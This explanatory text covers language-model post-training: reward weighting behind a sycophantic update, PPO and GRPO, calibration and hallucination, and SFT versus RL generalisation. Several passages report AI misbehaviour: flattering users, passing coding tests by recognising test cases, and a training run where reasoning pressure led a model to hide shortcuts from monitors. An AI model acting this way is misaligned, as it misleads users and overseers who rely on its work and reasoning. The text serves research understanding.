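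OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, and that their relative weights shape the result. The update that increased sycophancy added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes to the use of memory and the freshness of the data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

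Changing the weights of two reward signals can reverse which answer RL favors, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the honest answer scores 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points higher overall. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it scores 0.2 points lower, so RL now favors the flattering answer even though neither signal has changed.

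OpenAI's checks before release had the same weakness as the reward. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, as one would expect if it flattered them. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems, even when user trials look good.

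Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had released a model whose goals so clearly differed from the company's own. The model was sycophantic even though OpenAI's published guidelines explicitly discourage sycophancy. The company's explanation is plausible, but it was an early assessment, and OpenAI published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. Researchers are only beginning to develop general methods for this kind of diagnosis. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

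### PPO, step by step

Even with a perfect reward, somebody still has to turn scores into better parameters. Gao and colleagues, like OpenAI in its InstructGPT work, used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm from 2017. Each round of PPO goes as follows:

1. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each answer, and the program subtracts the KL penalty.
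3. A further network, the critic, estimates at each token how much reward the answer will eventually earn.
4. The program compares these estimates with what followed and gives each token an advantage A, which is positive if things went better than the critic expected.
5. The program makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less so, within a limit.
6. It also adjusts the critic, to bring its estimates closer to the rewards that the answers earned.

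The limit in the fifth step comes from the objective, which for each token is

min{ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A}

Here ρ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the policy generated the answer, and "clip" keeps ρ between the two bounds. Suppose the critic predicted a reward of 0.6 and the answer received 1, so A is 0.4, and let ε be 0.2. Raising the token's probability from 0.10 to 0.12 increases the objective from 0.40 to 0.48. Raising it to 0.15 leaves the objective at 0.48, which limits how much a single lucky answer can change the policy.

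An RLHF run with PPO usually keeps four large models in memory: the policy, the frozen starting model, the reward model and the critic. Two of them are being trained, which takes considerably more memory than running them. Developers have to choose ε, the KL weight, a learning rate for the policy and another for the critic, the batch size, and how far to trust the critic's estimates. These choices interact. For instance, if the critic learns too slowly, its estimates are wrong and the policy is trained on misleading advantages.

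Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, tried many settings for RLHF with PPO on models of about 7 billion parameters. The loss diverged in 37% of the runs, and the reward increased in only 15.0%. An experienced team would do better, since the paper was proposing an alternative to PPO and a search over settings inevitably includes bad ones. The results still indicate how easily a run can fail. Maximum likelihood training has no counterpart to PPO's critic, and its target doesn't change as the model learns.

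### Dropping the critic

GRPO, which DeepSeek used for R1, replaces the critic with a comparison among answers to the same prompt. The advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If one of four answers is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the correct answer an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58 each. Calculating advantages within the group saves memory and removes a source of error, but every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training penalizes good steps in a failed attempt.

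Most open-source developers switched to GRPO after R1. In November 2026, Wei, Pu and colleagues at the training-data company Scale AI tested whether that was the right choice. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* compares calculating advantages with a critic and without one, as GRPO does, in more than 1,200 training runs. Most runs were on simulated control tasks, and 96 were on language models with checkable rewards.

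Whether PPO or GRPO did better depended largely on batch size, the number of attempts per update. On maths problems, the best version of PPO led by 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points with batches of 4 and 16, while GRPO tied or led with batches of 1,024 and more. On command-line agent tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048.

Wei and colleagues explain this by how well each method's update points in the ideal direction, the one that would raise the expected reward fastest. For a batch of size B, the cosine of the angle between the two directions is approximately

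c / √(1 + ν/B)

where ν measures noise and c is the best value that a very large batch could reach. A critic reduces the noise, but its errors also lower c. Suppose PPO has c = 0.7 and ν = 100, and GRPO has c = 0.9 and ν = 400. With 100 attempts per batch, PPO's cosine is 0.49 and GRPO's 0.40. With 1,000, PPO reaches 0.67 and GRPO 0.76. Measurements on the control tasks matched the formula closely. They also showed that noise grows with the length of the task. In the simplest control task, GRPO overtook the version of PPO that relied most on its critic at a batch size of 4 when an attempt took 5 actions, and at 65,536 when it took 200.

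Compute use follows the same pattern. For the command-line agents, PPO with a batch of 128 matched GRPO with a batch of 512 using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At a batch size of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO with 18–29% less compute. So a critic is worth having when attempts are scarce or take a lot of compute, as in long agent tasks with limited compute. The agent results come from a single training run per setting, and the critics had access to reference answers or hidden tests, which an ordinary RLHF critic wouldn't have. The study also didn't use a flawed reward model, so it doesn't show which method copes better with one.

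### Passing the test without doing the task

A program that checks answers is harder to exploit than a reward model, but it tests only what its author thought to test. A model asked to fix a bug may pass the tests without fixing it, for example by writing code that recognises the test cases. RL then reinforces this shortcut just as it would a real solution. The effect is strongest on hard problems. If 15 of the 16 attempts in a GRPO group fail without cheating and the last one passes by cheating, the cheating attempt gets an advantage of 3.9 and is the only one the update encourages.

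Current models differ greatly in how often they take shortcuts that earn a high score without completing the task as intended. The security company Gray Swan tested 20 models for this behaviour, and *Google Gemini 3.8 Flash triche dans les tâches quotidiennes*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, reports rates of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Developers can evidently make such shortcuts rare, at least on tasks like these. However, the rates describe finished models and don't show how much RL with flawed tests contributed to them.

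Training can also make shortcuts harder to see. Models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this reasoning partly to catch cheating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which the training signal also acted on the written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common during training, while words connected with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

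If these figures refer to the same set of shortcuts, the number that went unmentioned roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer exposed to the training signal, mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant, which suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the omissions. This was one small run with indirect measures. Developers can also create such pressure by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how Anthropic exposed the reasoning of its Claude Mythos Preview model to the training signal in about 8% of episodes.

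### Remedies and what they cost

The usual protection against overoptimisation is the KL penalty. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it had the same effect as stopping training early. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting model, but the gold score at any given KL divergence was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty can therefore prevent the score from falling after its peak, but it can't raise the peak, and if it is too strong the policy misses some of the possible improvement. Setting it well requires an independent measure of quality, which usually means more human ratings. Gao and colleagues warn that their result for the penalty may depend on their training settings. They also found that RL uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so a safe KL limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for another.

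Another remedy is to train several reward models and distrust answers whose scores differ widely. Suppose three models score one answer 2.0, 2.0 and 1.8 and another 3.5, 0.5 and 2.9. The second answer has the higher average, 2.3 against 1.9, but a cautious developer can compare the lowest scores instead and choose the first. Using several models multiplies the computation needed for training and scoring. It also can't catch errors that all the models share, such as a bias toward long answers learned from the same raters. Eisenstein and colleagues, in a 2023 paper cited by Aouad and colleagues, concluded that such ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

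Developers can also collect fresh comparisons during training. The raters then see the policy's latest answers, including any that exploit the old reward model, and a new reward model can learn from their choices. If k rounds of this cover a total distance d, Gao and colleagues' curve implies an additional true reward of

β d log k

In the earlier example, with β = 0.4 and d = 4.48, splitting the training into two rounds would add 1.24 to a reward of 1.79. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because the formula assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first, and the curve is least reliable close to the starting point, where each short round takes place. Splitting the training also doesn't help with the raters' own biases. It requires a continuing supply of human judgements, and training has to wait while people make them.

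A developer can avoid the instability of PPO by keeping the reward model and dropping the RL algorithm. In SuperHF, the policy generates several answers to a prompt (16, for example), and the reward model scores them. The policy then takes one step of supervised training on the answer that scores highest, with a KL term that keeps it close to the starting model. These steps then repeat. In Mukobi and colleagues' experiments, reward increased in 85.4% of SuperHF runs and 15.0% of RLHF runs. Starting from an instruction-tuned model, SuperHF reached a higher reward than RLHF, and GPT-4 rated the two about equally on quality.

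SuperHF needs longer fine-tuning, and it inherits every error in the reward model. Mukobi and colleagues looked for reward hacking by checking whether the model's answers were becoming too similar. They needed the KL term to prevent this, which reduced the reward somewhat.

Plain imitation has no score to exploit, but it copies the errors in its data. If 5% of the example answers contain a certain mistake, a model that fits them well will make it in about 5% of similar answers. In the earlier example, if 60% of the example answers contained a joke, the imitator would joke about 60% of the time rather than 98%. Imitation tends to preserve the frequency of a flaw, while reward training can make the flaw more common or remove it, depending on how the reward scores it. Imitation can also overfit. Gao and colleagues describe overfitting as a special case of the same problem, in which the proxy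 is performance on a finite set of examples. Developers can filter out bad examples before training, but only those that the people or programs doing the filtering can recognise.

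## Factual accuracy and calibration

A model trained to imitate error-free text would still make false statements. Some facts appear too rarely for the model to learn them, and people usually don't write about things they don't know, so the text contains few examples of "I don't know". Likelihood training does tend to produce calibrated probabilities, which match how often the model is right. Reinforcement learning with the usual rewards weakens this match, but a reward designed to encourage calibration can improve it.

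### Why prediction produces calibrated probabilities

Suppose a model is right with frequency p on a set of similar questions and gives its answers a probability of q. If there is only one alternative answer, the average loss is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

which is lowest when q = p. A model that is right 70% of the time but gives its answers 90% has a loss of 0.76, and lowering the 90% to 70% would cut that to 0.61. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that pretraining should leave few adjustments as simple as this one undone.

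Calibration is harder to measure for open-ended answers, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same but have separate probabilities. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 mean Paris, the confidence is 70%. They tested models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on maths and trivia questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and the less accurate ones were no worse calibrated than the others.

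Base models were poorly calibrated when they reasoned step by step about maths. On grade-school problems their most common answer was almost always right, but it often had only a small lead over the others, so the models were underconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a model can adjust its total probability of reaching an answer only if it can predict that probability from the question alone, which it can't do on a hard maths problem. In support of this, they trained small add-ons to predict models' answers without the reasoning, and found that the models whose answers were easier to predict were better calibrated.

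### Falsehoods from a calibrated model

A model asked for the birthday of someone it has no information about might give each date a probability of 1/365. These probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but a date sampled from them will be wrong 364 times in 365. The model could say that it doesn't know, but likelihood training encourages that answer only as often as it appears in the training text.

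Kalai and colleagues turn this into a general bound by comparing writing statements with judging them. Their imaginary test is half true statements, drawn from the training distribution, and half plausible errors, picked at random. The language model serves as the judge and accepts any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. They prove that

rate of false statements ≥ 2 × (share of the test misjudged) − V/E − δ

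where V is the number of true statements. The calibration gap δ is the difference between how often the model and the training text produce statements above the threshold.

To prove this, suppose the judge accepts a share a of the errors and rejects a share b of the true text. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/E, so the model must produce these errors with a total probability of at least a. A calibrated model also puts about b of its probability below the threshold. True statements account for at most V/E of that, since there are V of them with at most 1/E each, and the rest is false. The model therefore makes false statements with a probability of at least about a + b − V/E. The sum a + b is twice the share of the test misjudged, because errors and true text each make up half of the test. If V/E and δ are small, a model that misjudges 15% of the test makes false statements about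 30% of the time or more.

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the bound depends on how many appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. If 200 of 1,000 mentions of birthdays concern people who appear only once, then roughly 20% of further mentions will concern people who haven't appeared at all, and the model can't have learned their birthdays. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) derived an earlier version of the bound, and the 2025 paper adds prompts and the option of saying "I don't know".

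The theorem's exact bound also subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. This lowers the guaranteed minimum error rate from 20% to about 8% with a million examples, and to about 18% with 100 million.

Other errors come from a model's limited ability rather than from missing facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and counted correctly. RL on reasoning can plausibly help with such errors, but reasoning can't recover a fact, such as a birthday, that wasn't in the training data.

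The theorem doesn't make false statements inevitable after post-training. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise says "I don't know" makes no errors. It is uncalibrated in the theorem's sense, because "I don't know" is far more common in its output than in the training text, but few users would mind.

### Why guessing pays

According to Kalai and colleagues, false statements survive post-training largely because of how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model is right with probability p, a guess then earns p on average, which is always at least as good as abstaining. If a wrong answer costs three points, a guess earns p − 3(1 − p), or 4p − 3:

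| Chance of being right | Wrong answers score 0 | Wrong answers score −3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

"I don't know" scores 0 under both schemes, so under the second one the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. In general, if a wrong answer is penalized t/(1 − t) points, answering with confidence t has the same expected score as saying "I don't know". (For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3, but the paper prints 2, apparently a slip.) Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to state such a threshold in each question.

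The choice of grading scheme can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose each knows the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. One abstains on the other 40, while the other guesses and gets 10 of them right. Under the usual scheme, the guesser wins by 70 to 60, despite giving 30 wrong answers. With a penalty of three points per wrong answer, the guesser scores −20 and the cautious model still scores 60. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining.

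The paper establishes that this incentive exists, but it has no training experiment, so it doesn't show how strongly the incentive has shaped actual models. Benchmarks affect a model only if developers use the results to choose data, settings or rewards, which they surely do to some degree. In RLVR the incentive acts on the model directly, because the standard reward of 1 or 0 scores answers the same way the benchmarks do.

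### Confidence before and after post-training

Researchers usually measure miscalibration by expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4's ECE on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, was 0.007 (0.7 percentage points) before post-training and 0.074 (7.4 points) afterwards. GPT-4's average exam score hardly changed.

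Post-training considerably raised GPT-4's scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions and sayings. Raters can often recognise these errors, which may explain why human feedback reduced them.

Overconfidence also varied widely between chat models of that period. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that GPT-4 was right on 93% of the answers to which it gave an average probability of 0.96, while GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of similarly confident answers.

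More recent measurements come mainly from open models, because companies rarely release base versions of their leading ones. Many of the post-trained models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. Among three versions of one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, they found that the base and SFT versions were fairly well calibrated, while the version trained with DPO after SFT was clearly worse. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) found that DPO had the worst calibration of the methods it compared. DPO learns from preferences without an RL loop, so these results don't establish how RL itself affects calibration.

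A reward for correct answers can cause overconfidence even if the checker never makes a mistake. For example, on some questions a model might give one answer 70% of the time and another 30%, with these also being their chances of being right. Sampling is then correct 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, whereas always giving the first answer is correct 70% of the time. The reward therefore pushes the model towards always giving the first answer, at which point its samples on each question all agree but are right on only 70% of questions. Even with a KL penalty of weight 0.1, the best policy gives the first answer 99% of the time. This helps someone who wants one good answer but misleads anyone who samples several and treats agreement as a sign of reliability.

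### Training on facts the model doesn't know

Yoav Goldberg (2023) sets out an argument that supervised training is the bigger threat to truthfulness when a model has to answer questions from what it has learned, rather than from a text in the prompt. His post credits a talk by John Schulman, then at OpenAI.

When the SFT data contains a question and its correct answer, and the model already knows the answer, training reinforces the habit of using its knowledge. If the model doesn't know the answer, it may just memorise the pair, which does little harm. But if it generalises from such examples, as developers hope it will, it learns to answer confidently without knowing the answer. Developers can't easily filter these examples out, because they don't know what the model knows. Goldberg adds that training a model to imitate another company's chatbot makes the problem worse. The model learns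 to answer questions that only the chatbot had the knowledge to answer, and possibly to abstain on questions it could have answered but the chatbot couldn't.

With RL, made-up answers are usually wrong and score badly, so in the long run the model should learn to rely on what it knows or to abstain. Goldberg admits two difficulties. A model that never says "I don't know" can't be rewarded for it, so it may first need some SFT examples of abstaining. The model may also start abstaining too much. The proposed remedy is a high reward for correct answers, a fairly low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for errors, but these rewards are hard to balance.

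Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, used a version of Google's PaLM 2 to test the claim about SFT. They asked the base model each question many times, with different example questions in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. Then they fine-tuned the model on equal-sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

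The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on held-out questions peaked, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. With longer training, accuracy closely followed

36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

where K and U are the known and unknown facts the model had learned, each as a share of the whole dataset. If the data is half known and half unknown, learning only the known half gives an accuracy of 40.6%, and learning everything gives 36.4%. The damage extended to facts the base model knew well. After full training on unknown facts alone, the model answered only 55.8% of those questions correctly, compared with 95.6% when training stopped early.

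SFT on unknown facts can do harm, but developers can mostly avoid it by stopping training early or filtering out those facts. Filtering also weakens the claim that RL is necessary, because if repeated sampling can show what a model doesn't know, developers could use SFT to train it to answer "I don't know" to those questions. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding that suggests this might work: on unfamiliar questions, fine-tuned models imitate the answers they saw for unknown facts in training.

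Gekhman and colleagues did not test RL, and in their main experiments they counted wrong answers without giving the model a way to abstain. The claim that reward teaches abstention also depends on how answers are scored. If errors and "I don't know" both earn 0, the model scores higher by guessing than by abstaining, because guesses are occasionally right.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence q after each answer and changed the reward to

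R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters use to grade probabilities. If the answer is right with probability p, the average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

which is highest when q = p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The average reward is then p², so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 30% chance, stating 30% earns 0.09 on average and claiming certainty earns −0.40.

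They called the method RLCR and compared it with ordinary RLVR, starting from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model. Training used HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and the researchers removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that many questions were uncertain. They also tested the models on six other sets of questions, including trivia, science and maths:

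| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on other tests | ECE on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLVR lowered ECE on HotpotQA because the model's answers got better, not because its confidence became more informative. The RLVR model behaved almost exactly like one that always claims to be certain, which would have an ECE of 0.37 at 63% accuracy and 0.46 at 53.9%.

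The base model's poor figures are consistent with the finding that base models are well calibrated, because the figures measure the confidence a model states in writing. Pretraining calibrates how often a model gives each answer, but a "95%" written after an answer is more generated text and needn't match those frequencies. Post-training can also affect the two kinds of confidence differently. Damani and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which RLHF models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities.

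On a question about who won an oceanography prize in 2018, the base model gave a wrong name with 95% confidence, and the RLVR model gave another with 100%. The RLCR model also gave a wrong name, but with 25% confidence. The new reward had not stopped the model from inventing an answer, but the low confidence did give the reader a warning. Developers could make such a model abstain by withholding answers below some level of confidence.

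RLCR has limits. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts where its accuracy was 12%, its ECE was 0.34, far better than RLVR's 0.88 but still poor. On an easy test of common sense, both models got about 91% right, but RLCR had the worse ECE, 0.30 against 0.09. RLVR scored well there because it was certain of every answer and most of its answers were right. With the newer Qwen3-8B, RLCR improved ECE on HotpotQA by less, from 0.36 to 0.23. RLCR also needs checkable answers, so it doesn't directly help with essays or advice.

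The accuracy term is essential. When Damani and colleagues rewarded calibration alone, the model learned to give worthless answers with zero confidence, which is perfectly calibrated. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score, which maximum likelihood uses, can cause the same collapse even with the accuracy term, because logarithmic penalties have no upper limit. In a guessing game with very uncertain outcomes, the model learned to give an invalid answer almost every time. On HotpotQA it did not collapse, and its results were only slightly worse than with the Brier score.

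### Whether RL or the reward is at fault

The difference in calibration between RLVR and RLCR seems to come mainly from the reward. Both runs used the same base model, training questions and RL algorithm, a version of GRPO. RLCR also had the model write an analysis of its uncertainty, but this explains little of the difference. Prompting the RLVR model to write one lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without one. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) also found that a calibration-aware version of RL gave lower ECE than plain GRPO, and that correcting the confidence scores after training helped both. DPO models are also overconfident, which is further evidence that the problem can arise without an RL loop.

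Some problems do come from the way RL works. It can't reinforce "I don't know" if the model never says it, and GRPO can distort even a sensible reward for saying it. Suppose abstaining gets a reward of 0.5, and in a group of 16 attempts 15 are wrong and one abstains. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the abstention gets an advantage of 3.9, the same as a correct answer would have got in its place. If the other 15 are correct, the abstention gets −3.9, the same as an error. The model therefore learns to abstain on hard problems as strongly as it would learn to solve them. Damani and colleagues dropped the division from their version of GRPO. *UCPO*, a 2026 conference paper, attributes reward hacking and overconfidence under such rewards to biased advantages, and normalises answers and expressions of uncertainty separately.

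Neither reward did much to fill gaps in the model's knowledge. The base model answered 13.5% of SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with 12.4% after RLVR on HotpotQA and 15.2% after RLVR on maths, with margins of error of about one point. After RLCR on either HotpotQA or maths, it answered about 12% correctly. Better-calibrated models would make fewer false statements on such questions only by declining to answer more of them, so users would have to accept fewer answers.

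## Generalisation, variety and forgetting

Developers post-train a model on a limited range of tasks, and people then use it for many others. RL usually damages ability outside the training tasks less than SFT does, mainly because it trains the model on answers it was already fairly likely to give. Most of the evidence for this comes from training with checkable rewards. Post-training also makes a model's answers more alike. The evidence for that comes mostly from training on human preferences, although SFT also causes much of the loss of variety.

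### A card game with new rules

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on two tasks with checkable answers, then tested it under different rules. In the first task, the model saw four playing cards and had to write an equation that used each number once and equalled 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated the new rule. With a king, a 7, a 5 and a 4, for example, (7 − 5) × 10 + 4 is correct under the training rule. Under the test rule the king counts as 13, so the same equation gives 30, and one correct answer is (13 − 5) × (7 − 4).

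The other task was to follow written directions through real city streets. The model learned to answer with compass directions, such as "northeast", but in the test it had to answer with relative ones, such as "left" and "slightly right". Both tasks had a version in text and one with images. For the image versions, the researchers also changed the images, switching from black card suits to red ones and from New York to cities around the world.

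Chu and colleagues took an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that had already been through some SFT and trained it further with either more SFT or RL, using the same amount of computing for each. During RL, a program checked each answer, returned a comment and let the model try again.

| Test | Initial SFT | More SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards in text, new rule | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards in images, new rule | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
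| Navigation in text, new directions | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation in images, new directions | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Cards in images, new colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation in images, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

RL improved every score and SFT lowered every one. The figures for new directions count single steps, and the SFT model's 1.3% is far worse than guessing. It presumably kept answering in compass directions whatever the prompt asked for, which fits the word "memorizes" in the paper's title. "Generalizes" fits less well for the new card rule, where the RL model still failed on about 85% of hands. Its gain there also depended on retries, falling from 6.0 percentage points with ten rounds of checking to 0.5 with one.

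RL still needed SFT first. When Chu and colleagues applied RL directly to the base model, every run failed because the model wrote long, rambling replies from which the program couldn't extract an answer to reward. DeepSeek had managed without SFT, and Chu and colleagues attributed the difference to the base model. RL also couldn't restore performance on the new rule when it started from a checkpoint that had been through too much SFT.

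### How much RL repairs

Since RL started from a model that had already been through SFT, some of its gains might have come from restoring ability lost during SFT. Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, tested this with the text version of the card game, tracking the score on the new rule throughout SFT. An 11-billion-parameter Llama model's score peaked at 17.5% early in SFT and fell to 9.0% by the end, while its accuracy on the training rule kept rising. RL then raised the score on the new rule to 15.4%. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score fell from a peak of 19.7% to 17.1% by the end of SFT, and RL returned it to 19.7%.

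RL recovered nearly all of what Qwen had lost and about three quarters of what Llama had lost. The paper gives 85% for Llama, which doesn't match its own scores. Neither model ended above its early peak, and RL cost some accuracy on the training rule. Jin and colleagues conclude that RL mainly restores what SFT damaged and doesn't create new abilities. Like Chu and colleagues, they found RL can't repair the damage if SFT goes on for too long.

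A developer could have done as well on the new rule alone by stopping SFT early, but only by testing on that rule to know when to stop. The evidence is also limited. All these percentages are consistent with a test of 234 hands, and if that was its size, Qwen's recovery amounts to six more hands solved.

Jin and colleagues also looked for the damage in the model's weight matrices. A matrix stretches its input by different amounts along different directions. Fine-tuning rotated these directions but hardly changed the amounts. Undoing the rotation for the 20% of directions with the most stretching, or for the first quarter of the model's layers, recovered 70–80% of performance on the new rule. This repair would take much less compute than RL.

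The choice of SFT examples also matters. A model trained only on examples in which kings count as 10 is unlikely to learn that the rule can change. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the SFT data to close the generalisation gap between SFT and RL in models that process images and text.

### SFT as RL with a strange reward

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, survey attempts to combine the two methods and describe SFT as a special case of RL. The SFT update is the same as an RL update in which only the exact example answer earns a reward, and the reward is

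1/π(y|x)

where π(y|x) is the model's current probability for that answer. If this is 50%, the reward is 2. If it is 1%, the reward is 100. SFT therefore pushes hardest towards answers that the model would rarely have given. That is useful when such an answer contains something new, but the model may also find it unlikely just because of an odd choice of words. One remedy in the survey multiplies each token's loss by the token's probability, which cancels this effect.

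The algebra is right, but this reward changes whenever the model does, unlike the reward in RLHF or RLVR, so the equivalence holds only for single updates and the two goals still differ. Jiang and colleagues' practical advice doesn't depend on the equivalence. They recommend adding an SFT loss to RL when a model needs to memorise more knowledge, and sampling from the current model, as RL does, when SFT generalises badly. Some methods apply SFT to the opening of an example solution and RL to the model's own continuation. Others switch to SFT whenever the model's success rate falls below a threshold. Such combinations became steadily more common from 2023 to 2025 in the applications the survey covers.

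### RLHF on unfamiliar requests

The main comparison for rewards based on human preferences is older. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, used 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models and had GPT-4 judge the models' answers against reference answers. Models trained to summarise Reddit posts had to summarise news articles. Models trained to follow instructions had to answer two new sets of requests, a mixture from public datasets and a harder set in which each request had several steps.

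RLHF scored higher than SFT on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. A method can do that without generalising better, so Kirk and colleagues also measured how far each score fell on unfamiliar inputs. For the news articles and the public mixture, both methods' scores fell by about the same amount. On the multi-step requests, RLHF's score fell clearly less. Kirk and colleagues suggest this is why RLHF models do well with real users, whose requests often differ a lot from the training data.

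The reward model generalised well from Reddit posts to news. It correctly predicted which summary people preferred 75.8% of the time for Reddit posts and 71.6% for news. But the RLHF models were trained using human comparisons that weren't used to train the SFT models, so their advantage could come from the extra data as well as from the method.

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) proves that RLHF should carry over to new examples if the reward model is linear and the data cover the important features. The error bound shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so four times as much data halves it. Theorems of this kind normally assume that the new examples come from the same source as the old ones. If this one does too, it wouldn't explain the result on multi-step requests.

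### Why answers become more alike

Kirk and colleagues also sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and measured how much they varied. They counted distinct sequences of words, used a separate model to compare the sentences' meanings, and another to check how often sentences from different summaries contradicted or implied one another. Summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning after RLHF than after SFT. The contradiction measure did not differ meaningfully.

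Even summaries of different posts were slightly more alike after RLHF. They did not become more alike in wording or meaning when the SFT model wrote 16 summaries of each post and the reward model picked the best, so the reward model alone can't be responsible. For instruction following, the measures showed no meaningful difference in variety, possibly because they suit short texts better than long ones.

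Kirk and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty reduced variety further and also reduced performance. They don't explain why. The penalty ought to help preserve variety, since it keeps the optimal policy closer to the SFT model, but a real training run needn't end near the optimal policy.

SFT can reduce variety just as much. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, asked successive versions of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 to continue poems and scored how much the continuations differed in meaning. Each stage of training roughly halved the score, from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after preference training with DPO.

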